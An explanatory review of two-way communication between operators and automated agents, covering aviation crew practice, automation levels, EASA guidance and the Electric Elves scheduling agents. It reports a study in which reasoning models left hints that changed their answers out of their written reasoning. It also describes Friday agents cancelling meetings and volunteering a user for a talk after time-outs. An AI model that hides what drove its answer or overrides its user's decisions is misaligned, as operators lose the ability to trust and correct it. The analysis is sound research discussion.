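# Two-Way Communication in Human-Autonomy Teams: Who Starts the Exchange, and When

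## What two-way communication means in a human-autonomy team

Human-autonomy teaming means designing automation to work with people as a teammate would. It is part of human factors research, the study of how people and machines work together. Many of its early examples came from aviation and the military, such as a pilot with a drone as a wingman or an airline dispatcher with planning software. The same ideas now apply to driverless taxis and AI programs that write code.

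Two-way, or "bi-directional", communication is an exchange that either party can start and in which each can inform, ask, answer, object and propose. It is one of the field's stated requirements. The NASA researcher Jay Shively has advocated it for years as a remedy for automation that people misread or trust too much. Shively (2016), in *Bi-Directional Communication*, a presentation to a NATO research group, called it a critical component of teaming. Shively (2021), in *Human Autonomy Teaming Architecture (Philosophy)*, listed it first among five principles, ahead of transparency, which is how well the operator can see what the machine is doing, why, and how sure it is.

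### A tool and a team member

A human-autonomy team consists of one or more people and one or more automated agents that depend on each other to reach a shared goal. The agent may be software, a vehicle or a robot. The operator is the person who works with the agent and is responsible for the outcome.

Flying shows how teaming differs from using a tool. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, compare a pilot setting heading and altitude on an autopilot to a passenger picking a floor in a lift. The same pilot would probably balk at flying a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of a trusted wingman. The pilot's life depends on both machines, but the autopilot does one narrow thing that the pilot can check, whereas the drone will make choices that the pilot cannot foresee. The pilot therefore has to know whether the drone's assessment of the threat matches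 their own, and whether the two can communicate when the threat changes.

Lyons and colleagues name five elements of a human-autonomy team. The machine needs agency, meaning the ability and authority to act without an order for each step. It must communicate with the person and make its intent understood. The person and machine need shared mental models, meaning a similar understanding of the task, of who does what and of each other's strengths. They must also be interdependent. Three of the five elements (communication, intent and shared models) depend on what the person and machine communicate to each other.

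In one study that Lyons and colleagues describe, about a third of workers who used technology they considered intelligent called it a teammate. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, a 2023 review, reserves the word "teaming" for the closest collaboration plus some social bonding, a standard that few working systems would meet. Interdependence is a more practical test of whether a human and a machine are a team, because an observer can check it by withholding what one party knows and seeing whether the other can still do the job.

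The word "teammate" does not imply equal rank. On the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Human-AI-Robot Teaming Technical Group* page, Nancy Cooke and colleagues write that treating a machine as a teammate does not put it in control or make it human-like, and that people may do better to think of it as a member of another species. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a 2026 review, reports that workers tend to see AI as a subordinate.

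### Levels of automation

An older way to describe how a person and a machine divide work is a scale with ten levels of automation. It comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remote-controlled underwater vehicles. At the first level, the person does everything. At the next few, the machine lists the choices, narrows them down or suggests one. Halfway up, it carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, and one level higher it goes ahead unless the operator vetoes it in time. Above that, it acts first and reports afterwards. At the top level, the machine decides whether to do the job and does all of it.

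A single level of automation rarely describes a whole system, so Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguished four functions that can each have their own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A car's navigation system, for example, collects and analyses traffic data without help, suggests a route, and leaves the steering to the driver.

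The ladder is already partly a scale of communication. Levels seven, eight and nine differ only in when the machine tells the operator what it did. It always does so at level seven, only when asked at level eight, and only when its own rules call for it at level nine. On this scale, the operator can say yes, say no or request a report, but cannot ask why, and the machine cannot object to an instruction.

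### Four components of an exchange

Shively, Coppin and Lachter, in a paper for NATO, define two-way communication by four components: a channel, a language, temporal coordination and symmetry. Their everyday example is a car navigation system, which directs a driver along an unfamiliar road but gives the driver no way to ask, "Why not my usual route?"

A channel carries messages between the driver and the navigation system. The system has a good channel to the driver, through a voice and a map, but the driver has a poor one back, through a keypad for the address and perhaps a button to accept a detour. Adding a microphone would widen the driver's channel but still leave the driver without an answer, because the two also need a language, a set of terms that both can use. To interpret "my usual route", the software must store which way this driver normally goes. To answer "why not?", it must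 have recorded why it rejected that route, in a form that it can put into words.

Temporal coordination concerns the timing of messages, which Lyons and colleagues consider as important as their content. A question the driver could answer easily in the driveway is a hazard at a busy junction, and an explanation that arrives after the turn is too late to help.

Symmetry means that both parties can make the same kinds of move. It is the component that the navigation system most plainly lacks, because the system speaks and proposes changes without being asked, while the driver can only obey, decline or ignore it. Symmetry is compatible with a strict hierarchy, as when a junior doctor questions a consultant who outranks her.

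Researchers on teams also distinguish push, which is giving information unasked, from pull, which is asking for it. In the studies of human teams that Lyons and colleagues review, members of effective teams push what others will need before they need it, and the best teams get by with fewer questions. Pull works only if the person knows there is something to ask about, and a driver who has not heard of the closed bridge will not ask. To push well, the sender has to judge what the receiver lacks and whether the information is worth interrupting the receiver's other work. If an agent pushes everything, its operator soon stops listening.

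### What has to pass between the parties

NASA's work on teaming divides the content of two-way communication into authority, context and options. Authority covers who does which task and how much the agent may do before consulting anyone. Context covers the goal, the constraints on possible plans, and the priorities that guide the team's trade-offs. Options are the candidate plans, along with the reasons for them, their predicted consequences and the agent's confidence in those predictions. Either the operator or the agent may propose an option, and the operator should be able to ask the agent to evaluate one.

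A single question can start an exchange that covers options, context and authority. Suppose the driver asks about the usual route and the navigation system replies that it is four minutes slower today. That is information about an option. The driver answers that the four minutes don't matter but the quieter road does, which gives the system context by correcting its assumption about the driver's priorities. If the driver adds that the system may switch routes without asking whenever this saves more than ten minutes, they have also agreed on a rule about authority. A one-way alert ("faster route available") would not have revealed the mistaken assumption or produced the new rule.

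### Opening an exchange and deciding its outcome

Initiative is the act of opening an exchange, or the right to do so. Linguists studied it in conversation well before researchers on human-autonomy teams did. In *Mixed Initiative in Dialogue*, Walker and Whittaker (1990) described human conversation as bidirectional, with each participant sometimes taking the lead. They blamed the lack of this two-way initiative for much of the trouble people had with expert systems at the time.

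*Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions* (Chu-Carroll and Brown, 1997) distinguishes dialogue initiative from task initiative. In its example, a student wants to take a course on language processing to meet a requirement, and asks an adviser for the lecturer's name. The adviser can simply give the name. If she instead points out that the student has not taken the prerequisite, she has the dialogue initiative, because she has changed what the two are talking about. If she also recommends a different course, she has the task initiative as well, because she is now proposing what to do.

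One participant often leads the conversation while the other leads the task. Chu-Carroll and Brown labelled about a thousand turns from planning conversations between a "manager" and a person playing a computer assistant. In 26.3% of the turns, the assistant led the conversation while the manager led the task. The reverse occurred in 0.4%. The first figure is approximate because three coders who labelled a sample agreed only moderately on who led the task.

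In the three replies, the adviser never enrols the student in anything. The authority to decide is separate from both kinds of initiative, so an agent can have a full right to start exchanges without any power to decide their outcome. The table lists the ways an exchange can start, using a car and its driver as the team. "Asks" and "objects" describe messages the software sends and do not imply that it has a mind.

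| Opening move | Example | What the driver still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Operator asks | "Why not my usual route?" | Whether the answer is good enough |
| Operator instructs | "Avoid the motorway." | Whether to keep to the instruction |
| Agent informs | "There is an accident ahead." | Whether to do anything about it |
| Agent asks | "Do you mind paying a toll?" | The answer |
| Agent proposes | "Another road would save six minutes." | Whether to take it |
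| Agent objects | "The road you chose closes at five." | Whether to insist |
| Agent commands | "Brake!" | Nothing, by the form of the message, though the driver still has the pedal |

A machine can also have authority without initiative. An automatic gearbox controls when to change gear but never starts an exchange with the driver about it.

### Crew resource management

The requirement for two-way communication came to human-autonomy teaming from the airlines. Crew resource management trains every crew member to take the initiative in speaking up while one person keeps command. Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm (1999), in *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation*, trace this training to a 1979 NASA workshop, where researchers reported that the human errors behind most air crashes were failures of communication, decision-making and leadership. After a United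 Airlines crash in 1978, American accident investigators cited both the captain's failure to accept what junior crew members told him and the flight engineer's lack of assertiveness. United started the first comprehensive American programme in 1981, and some pilots denounced the early courses as "charm school".

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil flying in the United States, lists specific behaviours of a good crew in its 2004 guidance to airlines, *Crew Resource Management Training*. Crew members state their information "with appropriate persistence until there is some clear resolution". They question one another's decisions and answer such questions without defensiveness, and the airline promises no reprisals for appropriate questioning. The captain remains in command, and the aim is to balance respect for authority with assertiveness.

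The promise about reprisals followed a 1996 accident in which a Continental Airlines DC-9 crashed in Houston. The first officer had asked for a go-around, which means breaking off the landing to try again. The captain rejected the request, and the first officer did not challenge him, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The first officer had started the exchange but did not continue it after the captain refused. The investigators' recommendations led the FAA to tell airlines to train crew members to challenge such refusals and to protect those who do.

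Helmreich and colleagues thought that accident rates could never show whether the training prevents accidents, because crashes are too rare and the programmes too varied. Observers on ordinary flights did find that crews behaved better after training that included simulator practice and regular refreshers. But surveys some years later showed that pilots' acceptance of the basic ideas had declined even with refreshers, and a small group at every airline had rejected them from the start.

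In the FAA's version, crew members question the automation, check its status and programming, and announce what they enter into it, but the automation isn't expected to challenge the crew. Researchers on human-autonomy teams extended the rule so that the agent would also alert the operator when it detects a problem, while the operator, like the captain, still makes the final decision.

### Time pressure and severity

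How much two-way communication a team can use depends on time pressure and severity. Time pressure is how little time remains before a decision loses its value, compared with the time an exchange takes. Ten seconds before a motorway exit, there is time to tell the driver "take the next exit" but not to discuss the driver's usual route, since the driver has to notice the message, understand it, form a view, reply and then still steer. Severity is how much harm a wrong decision would do, and how hard it would be to undo. A driver who takes a wrong turn in a suburb loses a few minutes and can turn round, but an airliner low on fuel that heads for the wrong airport may be unable to reach another.

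Consulting is difficult when a situation is both severe and urgent, because the severity is a reason to consult but the time pressure is a reason not to. In these situations, the team has to communicate beforehand, through a plan that the operator can call up quickly, which the literature calls a play. When there is plenty of time and little at stake, an exchange is easy but may not be worth the interruption.

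The two parties may also differ in what they know about the deadline. The FAA wants flight crews to practise telling the cabin how much time an emergency leaves, because the lead flight attendant needs to know this to brief colleagues and prepare the passengers. She cannot work it out from the cabin, so the flight crew has to tell her without being asked.

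## Arguments for the requirement and objections to it

NASA's researchers proposed two-way communication as a remedy for problems with automation that tend to occur together. Automation is brittle, meaning that it fails outside the conditions its designers planned for. It is also often opaque, so the operator cannot see what it is doing or why. Operators rely on it in conditions it cannot handle, and they lose practice at the work it does for them. An operator who trusts the system too much may not notice when conditions move outside its range. When the system then stops or malfunctions, the operator is out of practice and has to work out what is happening from displays that provide little explanation.

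### Air France 447

One of their examples is the loss of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. According to the *Final Report* (2012) of the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. In the BEA's timeline, his colleague asked him several times to descend, and he did lower the nose for a while. A continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the disconnection, but he kept raising the nose. The warning stopped after 54 seconds, when the speed readings became invalid, although the aircraft was still falling. It started again when he lowered the nose and the readings recovered. The recording ends less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

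Dialogue with the automation might have helped in the first minute. The crew never connected the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it, and one unprompted sentence from the aircraft ("airspeed unreliable, hold this pitch and thrust") might have prompted them to do so. Later they needed an explanation of why the stall warning had stopped, and they had no time to ask for one. But the two pilots could already talk to each other, and that did not save the flight, so although the accident is good evidence of the problem, it is weak evidence that two-way communication with the automation would solve it.

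### Brittleness

The argument from brittleness has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Automation fails when it meets conditions that its designers did not provide for.
2. In some of these cases, a person on the spot has the fact that the automation lacks.
3. The person can supply that fact only if the automation has a way to receive it and use it.
4. Therefore the automation needs a channel from the operator as well as one to the operator.

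Shively, Lachter and colleagues (2018), in *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, give the example of an airliner that has to divert because someone on board is ill. The pilot may have more information about the hospitals near each airport than the planning software has. If the software has no way to take in that information, the pilot can only accept its ranking of airports or discard it.

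The argument is sound, but it justifies only part of the requirement, a channel from the person to the machine. It does not show that the machine should ever start an exchange. An advocate could add that the pilot won't think to mention the hospitals without learning that the software lacks the information, which is a reason for the software to ask. But this applies only to gaps the software can detect. If a camera focuses on the nearest face when the photographer wanted the flower behind it, the camera has done what its program specifies, and nothing in the program would prompt a question.

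The second premise also becomes less likely to hold as automation improves. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by scientific advisers to the US government, describes an "automation conundrum": the more reliable the automation, the less likely its overseers are to have the critical information and be able to take over. This is partly because people do other work when automation frees them to, so the person who is supposed to supply the missing fact may have stopped following events some time ago.

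### Shared awareness

A team needs two-way communication to share situation awareness, which is knowing what is going on, what it means and what is likely to happen next. In a NATO paper, Shively, Coppin and Lachter list four ways team members can come to share it, drawn from Alberts, a researcher on military command. Two of them require two-way communication. In the other two, team members' understandings of the situation diverge unless the members cross-check, which also requires two-way communication.

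Shively and colleagues give an example of how teammates' understanding of a situation can diverge. Two pilots hear the same radio clearance to descend, but one hears 27,000 feet and the other hears 26,000. Neither has reason to suspect a mismatch until one says the number aloud. A person and a machine differ more from the start than two pilots do, because the machine takes in sensor data in more detail than any person can process, while the person is better at understanding other people, who usually set the goals.

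How much the operator and the software need to share is open to dispute. No operator could absorb everything the software records, and most of it would be useless to them. They must share whatever the next decisions depend on, and people are poor at noticing when they no longer do. Joe, O'Hara and colleagues (2014) report in *Identifying Requirements for Effective Human-Automation Teamwork*, a review for the nuclear power industry, that members of human teams tend to assume that if they know what is happening in the plant, they also know what their colleagues are thinking and doing. They therefore see little need to check.

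A natural alternative to dialogue is a better display, which would let the operator see the agent's picture of the situation at any time. But the National Academies committee found that greater transparency helps only once the operator's attention is on the system, and it expects that attention to be elsewhere most of the time. This is a better reason for letting the agent start an exchange than the argument from brittleness, provided the agent can detect that something has changed.

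### Trust

Lachter, Brandt and Shively (2017), in *Developing a General Framework for Human Autonomy Teaming*, argue that communicating automation's reasoning to operators raises their trust when trust is appropriate and lowers it when it isn't, so they can focus their supervision where it is needed. Joe and colleagues describe the two mistakes this would prevent. Operators who trust automation too much fail to monitor it, and large errors build up before anyone notices, while those who trust it too little switch it off or ignore it and lose its benefits.

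The argument has three premises: an agent's reliability varies from case to case, the operator cannot see this variation in the recommendation alone, and the agent's reasons and stated confidence reveal it. The first two are easy to accept. A driver who accepts an 80% chance of arriving on time can leave later than one who wants 99%, and a navigation system that gives a single arrival time serves neither of them.

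The third premise is much less certain. A stated confidence of 90% helps only if the agent is right about nine times in ten when it gives that figure. A fluent reason can also raise trust in a bad recommendation as easily as in a good one. Whether explanations help people match their trust to the agent's reliability therefore has to be tested in experiments, such as those with NASA's diversion planner and with laboratory teams.

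### Catching errors before the action

Airline crews use a routine called "verbalize, verify, monitor". Before acting, a pilot states the intention ("I intend to turn right") or checks it ("Is the next turn to the right?"). A colleague confirms or corrects it, and both watch the result. Shively and colleagues treat two-way communication as the counterpart of this routine in teams that include automation. An agent following the routine would state how it has interpreted an instruction before carrying it out.

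People give instructions that can be read in more than one way, and a misreading is usually easier to correct before the agent acts than after. The operator cannot tell which reading the agent has adopted unless the agent reveals it, so the agent should state its reading and the operator should be able to correct it. This argument assumes the least of the four because it does not require the agent to detect the limits of its own competence or to explain its reasoning accurately.

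The requirement has some support from research on human crews. In a study of nuclear control rooms that Joe and colleagues describe, crews did better in simulated emergencies when they kept more closely to three-way communication, in which the receiver repeats a message and the sender confirms it.

The routine can still become an empty ritual. Suppose a driver tells a navigation system to avoid the motorway and it answers, "Avoiding the motorway." The driver has learned only that the system heard the instruction. If it answers, "I'll take the coast road, which adds forty minutes," the driver can see what the instruction will lead to and may withdraw it. The agent should therefore state its planned action and the consequences rather than repeat the instruction. Even then, an operator who has approved the last two hundred restatements may approve the next one without listening to it. Restating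 also doesn't correct an instruction that the agent has understood but that is wrong, so in that case the agent has to object.

### Reasons from a neural network

NASA's researchers doubted that two-way communication would work with every kind of automation. They named neural networks, which learn from examples, and genetic algorithms, which produce solutions by repeated variation and selection, because neither had the structure needed to give a rationale for its recommendations. This was a serious exception, since the trust argument depends on rationales and neural networks were becoming the most capable automation available.

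Large language models, which are neural networks, have since removed part of the difficulty. They can take a correction in ordinary words, answer questions about a plan and give a reason for almost any recommendation. Of the four components of an exchange, they supply the language, which a keypad and a map could not. But the reason they give may not be the one that produced the recommendation.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so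 the percentages may not hold for later ones. The test used exam questions rather than cockpit tasks, but it shows that a readable explanation can leave out what changed the answer.

How much an unfaithful reason harms an operator depends on how the operator uses it. If an agent says it recommends an airport because the runway is longer, the operator can look up the runway, so the reason is useful even if something else drove the recommendation. But an unfaithful reason misleads an operator who uses it to judge whether to trust the agent on the next diversion, when there may be no time to look anything up. This result therefore weakens the trust argument more than the error-catching argument, which only requires the agent to state what it is about to do so that the operator can compare that with what it does.

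### The cost of talking

Every exchange takes attention away from something else, and the operator whose help the agent needs may be the busiest person on the team. Shively and colleagues accept this objection. Software on an airliner could propose a new trajectory every time the wind shifted slightly, and the crew would have too many proposals to handle. They suggest a working agreement, a set of rules fixed in advance for who does what and when the automation should start an exchange. Under one such rule, the software proposes a change only if the difference in risk or cost passes a threshold. Under another, it makes small changes without approval. The NASA researchers would also move discussion to quieter moments. For example, a commuter could settle the rules for rerouting before departure, and any question that arises on the road could wait until the car is between turns.

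This is a good answer for routine traffic, but it moves much of the work to whoever sets the thresholds, and that person cannot foresee every case. It also doesn't settle how the software should interrupt. If the software detects that the pilot is overloaded and takes over a task, it has to tell the pilot, which adds to the load. Shively and colleagues suggest letting the pilot trigger such a change by voice or with a button, so that the pilot picks the moment, but they leave the problem to further research. The National Academies committee also lists untimely interruptions among the problems that need work. An agent can at least estimate whether a particular question is worth the interruption, as the agents in Electric Elves did.

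Communication can be essential in a crisis. The nuclear crews that did better in simulated emergencies also communicated more, for instance by speaking up when they saw the state of the plant change. However, the crew members had long training in the same procedures, and an operator and a program have much less in common to build on.

### Time pressure and practised models

Scali and Macredie (2019) take the point about time further in *Shared Mental Models as a Way of Managing Transparency*. Software can keep up with situations that move too fast for a person. As the pace rises, the agent has more to explain and the person has less time to take it in. Because human capacity is fixed, explaining more at that point makes matters worse, and the agent can only compress the information or leave some of it out.

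Their example is a human driver and a software navigator who must visit a series of places that the navigator learns about during the mission. When there are few places, the navigator can give each one's exact position and the order in which it plans to visit them. When it learns about new places too quickly for that, it switches to a coarser description, which shows where on the map the remaining places are concentrated and gives an exact position only for the next stop. Both descriptions are shared mental models, simplified accounts of the situation that each party can reason with. The switch works only if the driver has practised with both and can tell clearly which one is in use.

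Scali and Macredie offer this as a hypothesis, and their paper reports no experiment. It is plausible, but it is a weaker objection to two-way communication than it seems, because the driver and navigator still exchange messages using the coarser picture and could agree on it only by communicating beforehand. The paper does challenge the idea that an agent should always give fuller reasons when more is at stake. The coarser picture also leaves out detail by design. If the driver needs to know about one particular bridge, a map of concentrations won't show it, and there may be no time to ask.

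NASA's researchers made urgent situations an exception to their requirement because there is no time for full communication. In the most urgent cases, the machine acts alone. The National Academies report describes a system in US Air Force fighters that takes over the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The system has saved lives, although the report adds that it may make pilots complacent. A question would not help a pilot at that point, so any useful discussion of when the system should step in has to happen on the ground.

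### The word "teammate"

Joe and colleagues start from the principles of good human teamwork, but they object that earlier efforts to make automation a "team player" rely on loose, popular notions of how human teams work and overlook how automation differs from people. They argue that people can give automation the authority to act, but that it cannot assume responsibility and has no concern for the consequences of its actions.

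Other researchers question whether machines should be compared to teammates at all. Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued in 2007 that robots lack the humanlike mental models and sense of self that people need in a teammate, and that human teams would therefore come to distrust and reject them. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman prefers to think of even very capable software as a powerful tool under human control. He thinks calling software a teammate obscures the fact that people remain responsible for what it does.

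Defenders of two-way communication can reply that the requirement does not depend on calling the software a "teammate". A navigation system can alert a driver that a road closes at five without being responsible for the journey. This reply seems right about responsibility. If the word "teammate" leads people to expect loyalty or good judgement from software, designers can stop using it without giving up two-way communication.

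Part of the objection still holds because the case for two-way communication borrows so much from airline crews. Crew resource management dealt with captains who did not want to listen and juniors who were afraid to speak. Shively and colleagues point out that automation has no such fear, so the problem that carries over is getting the human to listen. But first officers also have motives to speak up that software lacks, including their own survival, and they may raise a worry that no procedure mentions. Conventional software gives only the warnings its designers provided for. A language model can give others, but whether it does so at the right moment depends on its training and instructions, since it has nothing of its own at stake in the flight.

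### Initiative and command

If the agent may start exchanges, object and make proposals, the operator could end up in command only in name. The standard reply is that an agent can take the initiative in communication without gaining authority over decisions. Lachter and colleagues pair two-way communication with the principle that the operator directs who has authority over what, and Shively and colleagues expect the pilot to remain in command for the foreseeable future.

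Some evidence supports letting the operator decide how much the machine does. The National Academies report cites a 2021 review by Calhoun of studies that compared letting the operator adjust the level of automation with letting the system adjust it. Operator control generally did better on workload, performance and users' preference, though Calhoun found only a limited number of studies. However, operators are sometimes too busy to change the level themselves when they most need it changed.

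Shively and colleagues, however, allow exceptions to human command. They suggest that if a pilot departs significantly from the flight plan without a plausible explanation, the automation may have authority to contact air traffic control or the airline's dispatchers and, in extreme cases, to take control of the aircraft. The same could apply if the pilot is incapacitated. Few people would want the software to do nothing while an unconscious pilot's aircraft descended. But the first exception requires someone to decide what counts as a plausible explanation, and a system that makes this judgement in flight has authority over the captain when the two disagree most.

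Command can also weaken without a formal transfer. Shively and colleagues want automation to have several ways of getting the attention of a pilot who isn't listening, the equivalent of a touch on the shoulder. But software can repeat an objection indefinitely, and a tired operator may give way just to end the exchange. The right to refuse gives little protection against that, but a working agreement could protect the operator by limiting how often the agent may repeat an objection once the operator has heard it and decided.

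### How official bodies have taken it up

The National Academies committee, which wrote mainly with military operations in mind, accepted the aim but treated most of the design as still needing research. It called for studies of when control should pass between person and machine, who should start the transfer and how. It was more positive about plays, which had reduced operators' workload in experiments, even in conditions they were not designed for. Plays also give people and automation a common vocabulary for stating intentions and reporting results. The committee noted that, as of 2022, nobody had combined plays with more advanced AI based on deep learning.

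The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further and built the idea into guidance for manufacturers. In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sorts AI into four levels by its relationship to the human user. Level 0 AI processes information without any link to a decision. Level 1 AI assists a person who decides. Level 2 AI takes decisions or actions automatically under human oversight, in "cooperation or collaboration" with the person. Level 3 covers advanced automation with little or no real-time human intervention.

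EASA added human-AI teaming to its guidance as level 2 in the second issue of its concept paper on AI, published in March 2024. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, lists the two parts of level 2 as 2A, cooperation, and 2B, collaboration. The key difference between them is communication. In cooperation, the system helps the user towards the user's own goal, follows a division of tasks fixed in advance, and reports what it has done. The user and the system don't need a shared understanding of the situation. In collaboration, they work towards a shared goal and can change the plan and the division of tasks as they go, so they need a shared understanding and the means to communicate it.

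The guidance turns this into objectives for designers. A collaborating system should be able to recognise when the current strategy is poor, propose a better one, argue for it, and deal with the user's rejection. This comes close to the requirement as Shively and colleagues state it, but adds the human's right to refuse. The guidance doesn't specify how hard or how long the system may argue before it has to accept the refusal.

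None of this is binding yet. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that public comments closed in March 2026, that EASA had yet to respond to them, and that a second proposal will apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation. A draft third issue of the concept paper followed in June, with comments due by 12 August. It extends the guidance to level 3, where the human user may be "either remotely present, or not present during the operation" (EASA, 2026).

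That extension again raises the question of who is responsible. According to Halldale's *Heads of Training Push for AI Oversight; EASA Sets Out Its Response*, EASA's proposal leaves responsibility with the end user at all times. An absent user cannot question the system or reject its proposals. In its conference paper, EASA advises aviation authorities to ask applicants who remains responsible for a decision or action when the automation is advanced.

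## Electric Elves, an office assistant that had to decide when to ask

An agent that may start an exchange has to decide when a question is worth the interruption. Researchers at the University of Southern California faced this problem in 2000 with Electric Elves, which they used in their own office. They set out to study how software agents coordinate, and only later found that they also had to work out how much each agent should decide without its user.

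Each user, the operator in this team, had an agent called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes how Friday could reschedule a meeting when its user was running late, order lunch, volunteer its user to give a talk, and post the user's location on a web page. It contacted the user through a dialog box on the office computer, a mobile phone or a Palm handheld with a GPS receiver. The Fridays also exchanged messages, so when one postponed a meeting, the others could tell their own users.

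The most frequent and most difficult decision was whether a user would get to a meeting on time. The user usually knew, while Friday had to estimate this from location and past behaviour. But each question took the user's attention, and a user who was driving or talking to someone might not reply while colleagues waited.

### The first version and its mistakes

The first version of Friday learned from examples. For each decision, it recorded about a dozen facts about the situation, asked the user what to do, and asked whether it should make such decisions alone in future. From the answers it built two decision trees, which are branching sets of tests. Friday used one tree to decide whether to ask or act, and the other to choose the action.

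When the first tree's result was to ask, Friday waited for a reply indefinitely, and colleagues who had turned up for the meeting waited too. The researchers therefore added a time limit. If the user had not replied within five minutes, Friday acted alone. This helped, but once the system was running day and night it made some serious mistakes:

- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
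- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- One Friday postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he did not want to give, again after a time-out.

The Friday agent that postponed a meeting almost 50 times was applying its learned rule correctly. Any one of those delays might have been reasonable, but the rule didn't account for the earlier delays or the nuisance to everyone else. In the two cases that involved a time-out, Friday had classified the decision as the user's, then made it anyway with little or no new information.

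Five minutes was also the wrong limit for many situations. Scerri and colleagues estimate that users took five minutes on average to answer a dialog box at their desks, about an hour to answer on the handheld, and about two days to decide whether to give a presentation. In their model, a reply is equally likely at every moment, so a user at a desk has a 63% chance of replying within five minutes. A user away from the office with the handheld has only about an 8% chance, so asking and then acting after five minutes is nearly the same as not asking.

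A longer limit would have given the user more time but kept the colleagues in the meeting room waiting longer. As long as Friday could hand the decision over only once, it had to risk either a bad decision or a late one.

### A planned sequence of moves

To address this, the researchers had Friday plan several moves in advance. They call such a plan a transfer-of-control strategy. Some moves give the decision to the user or the agent, usually for a limited time. Others change the arrangements with the rest of the team, for example by postponing the meeting. A postponement inconveniences the other people, but it relieves the time pressure by giving the user longer to reply or arrive.

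Suppose a user is away from the office shortly before a three o'clock meeting. One possible plan is:

1. At ten to three, Friday asks whether she will be on time. If she replies, her answer settles the matter.
2. If she has not replied by three, Friday postpones the meeting to quarter past and notifies the other Fridays.
3. It leaves the question open while it waits.
4. If she still has not replied by quarter past, Friday decides from her last known location.

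Friday chose between plans by their expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. The calculation needs four things: how good the user's decision and Friday's decision are likely to be, how likely the user is to reply by any given time, how much it costs the team to wait, and what a postponement costs and how much time it gains. If the quality of each party's decision stays constant, the expected value of asking and then acting at time T is:

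EV = ∫₀ᵀ f(t) [Q(user) − W(t)] dt + [1 − F(T)] [Q(agent) − W(T)]

Q is the expected quality of a decision, and W(t) is the penalty for waiting until time t. The function f(t) describes how likely a reply is at each moment, and F(T) is the chance that one has arrived by time T. The first part of the formula covers cases where the user replies in time, and the second covers cases where Friday has to decide. Postponing subtracts a penalty of its own but reduces the penalty for waiting from then on.

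The model also implies that Friday should take a decision back once the expected harm from further waiting exceeds the advantage of the user's judgement over its own. If the harm from waiting grows at a steady rate and a reply is equally likely at every moment, the case for waiting is as good after an hour as it was at the start, so an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting. A time-out makes sense when each minute of waiting does more harm than the last, as it does when more and more people are losing patience in a meeting room.

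Buying time is most useful when the user has a moderate chance of replying. A user who is almost certain to reply soon doesn't need the extra time, and one who is very unlikely to reply won't use it. Scerri and colleagues calculated the value of each plan for their own office and found that no plan was best in every situation. The units are arbitrary, and higher is better.

| Meeting and user | Decide alone | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then decide | Ask, postpone, then decide |
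|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, active participant in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, active participant away from the department | 14.8 | about −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, passive participant away from the department | 14.6 | about −200 quadrillion | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The enormous losses come from the assumption that the harm from waiting grows exponentially, so they are evidence that waiting indefinitely is a bad plan, but they don't measure how bad. The bottom row is more informative. It shows that when a passive participant in a large meeting is away and slow to reply, asking is no better than deciding alone, and postponing the meeting is worse because it disrupts so many people.

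The best plan also changes when the user moves, say from the office to the car park. The researchers therefore used a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the probability that each action leads to each next situation. A computer can use this model to work out the best action for every situation in advance. Each meeting had 2,800 possible situations, which differed in such things as the time left, the user's location and whether the user had replied. Every postponement carried a penalty, so one long delay was better than many short ones, and the model did not allow a fourth postponement. The penalty for wrongly cancelling an important meeting was large enough that Friday would ask first.

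Users could set their own limits. Some limits forbade Friday to move meetings to lunchtime, and another required it to hand over the decision five minutes before a meeting if it had already told colleagues whether the user was coming. These limits function like the working agreements that Shively and colleagues propose for cockpits. Together, the users' ten limits eliminated 1,180 of 2,760 situations in one version of the model, but so many choices remained that Friday still needed the calculation.

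### What happened in the office

Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and their Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of those changes by itself. The agents also ran seven auctions to choose presenters for research meetings. They settled five without human help, and people decided the other two because of unusual circumstances, such as a first-time visitor. The group sent very few emails about late meetings.

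Scerri and colleagues report that the new version never repeated the serious mistakes. Its remaining errors were typically small, such as asking a few minutes earlier than necessary. This is encouraging, but the designers were among the users, there was no comparison group, and the researchers acknowledge that subjective feedback made it hard to tell whether a decision was the best one. The before-and-after comparison is more persuasive, because Friday was doing the same kind of work in the same office when the serious mistakes stopped.

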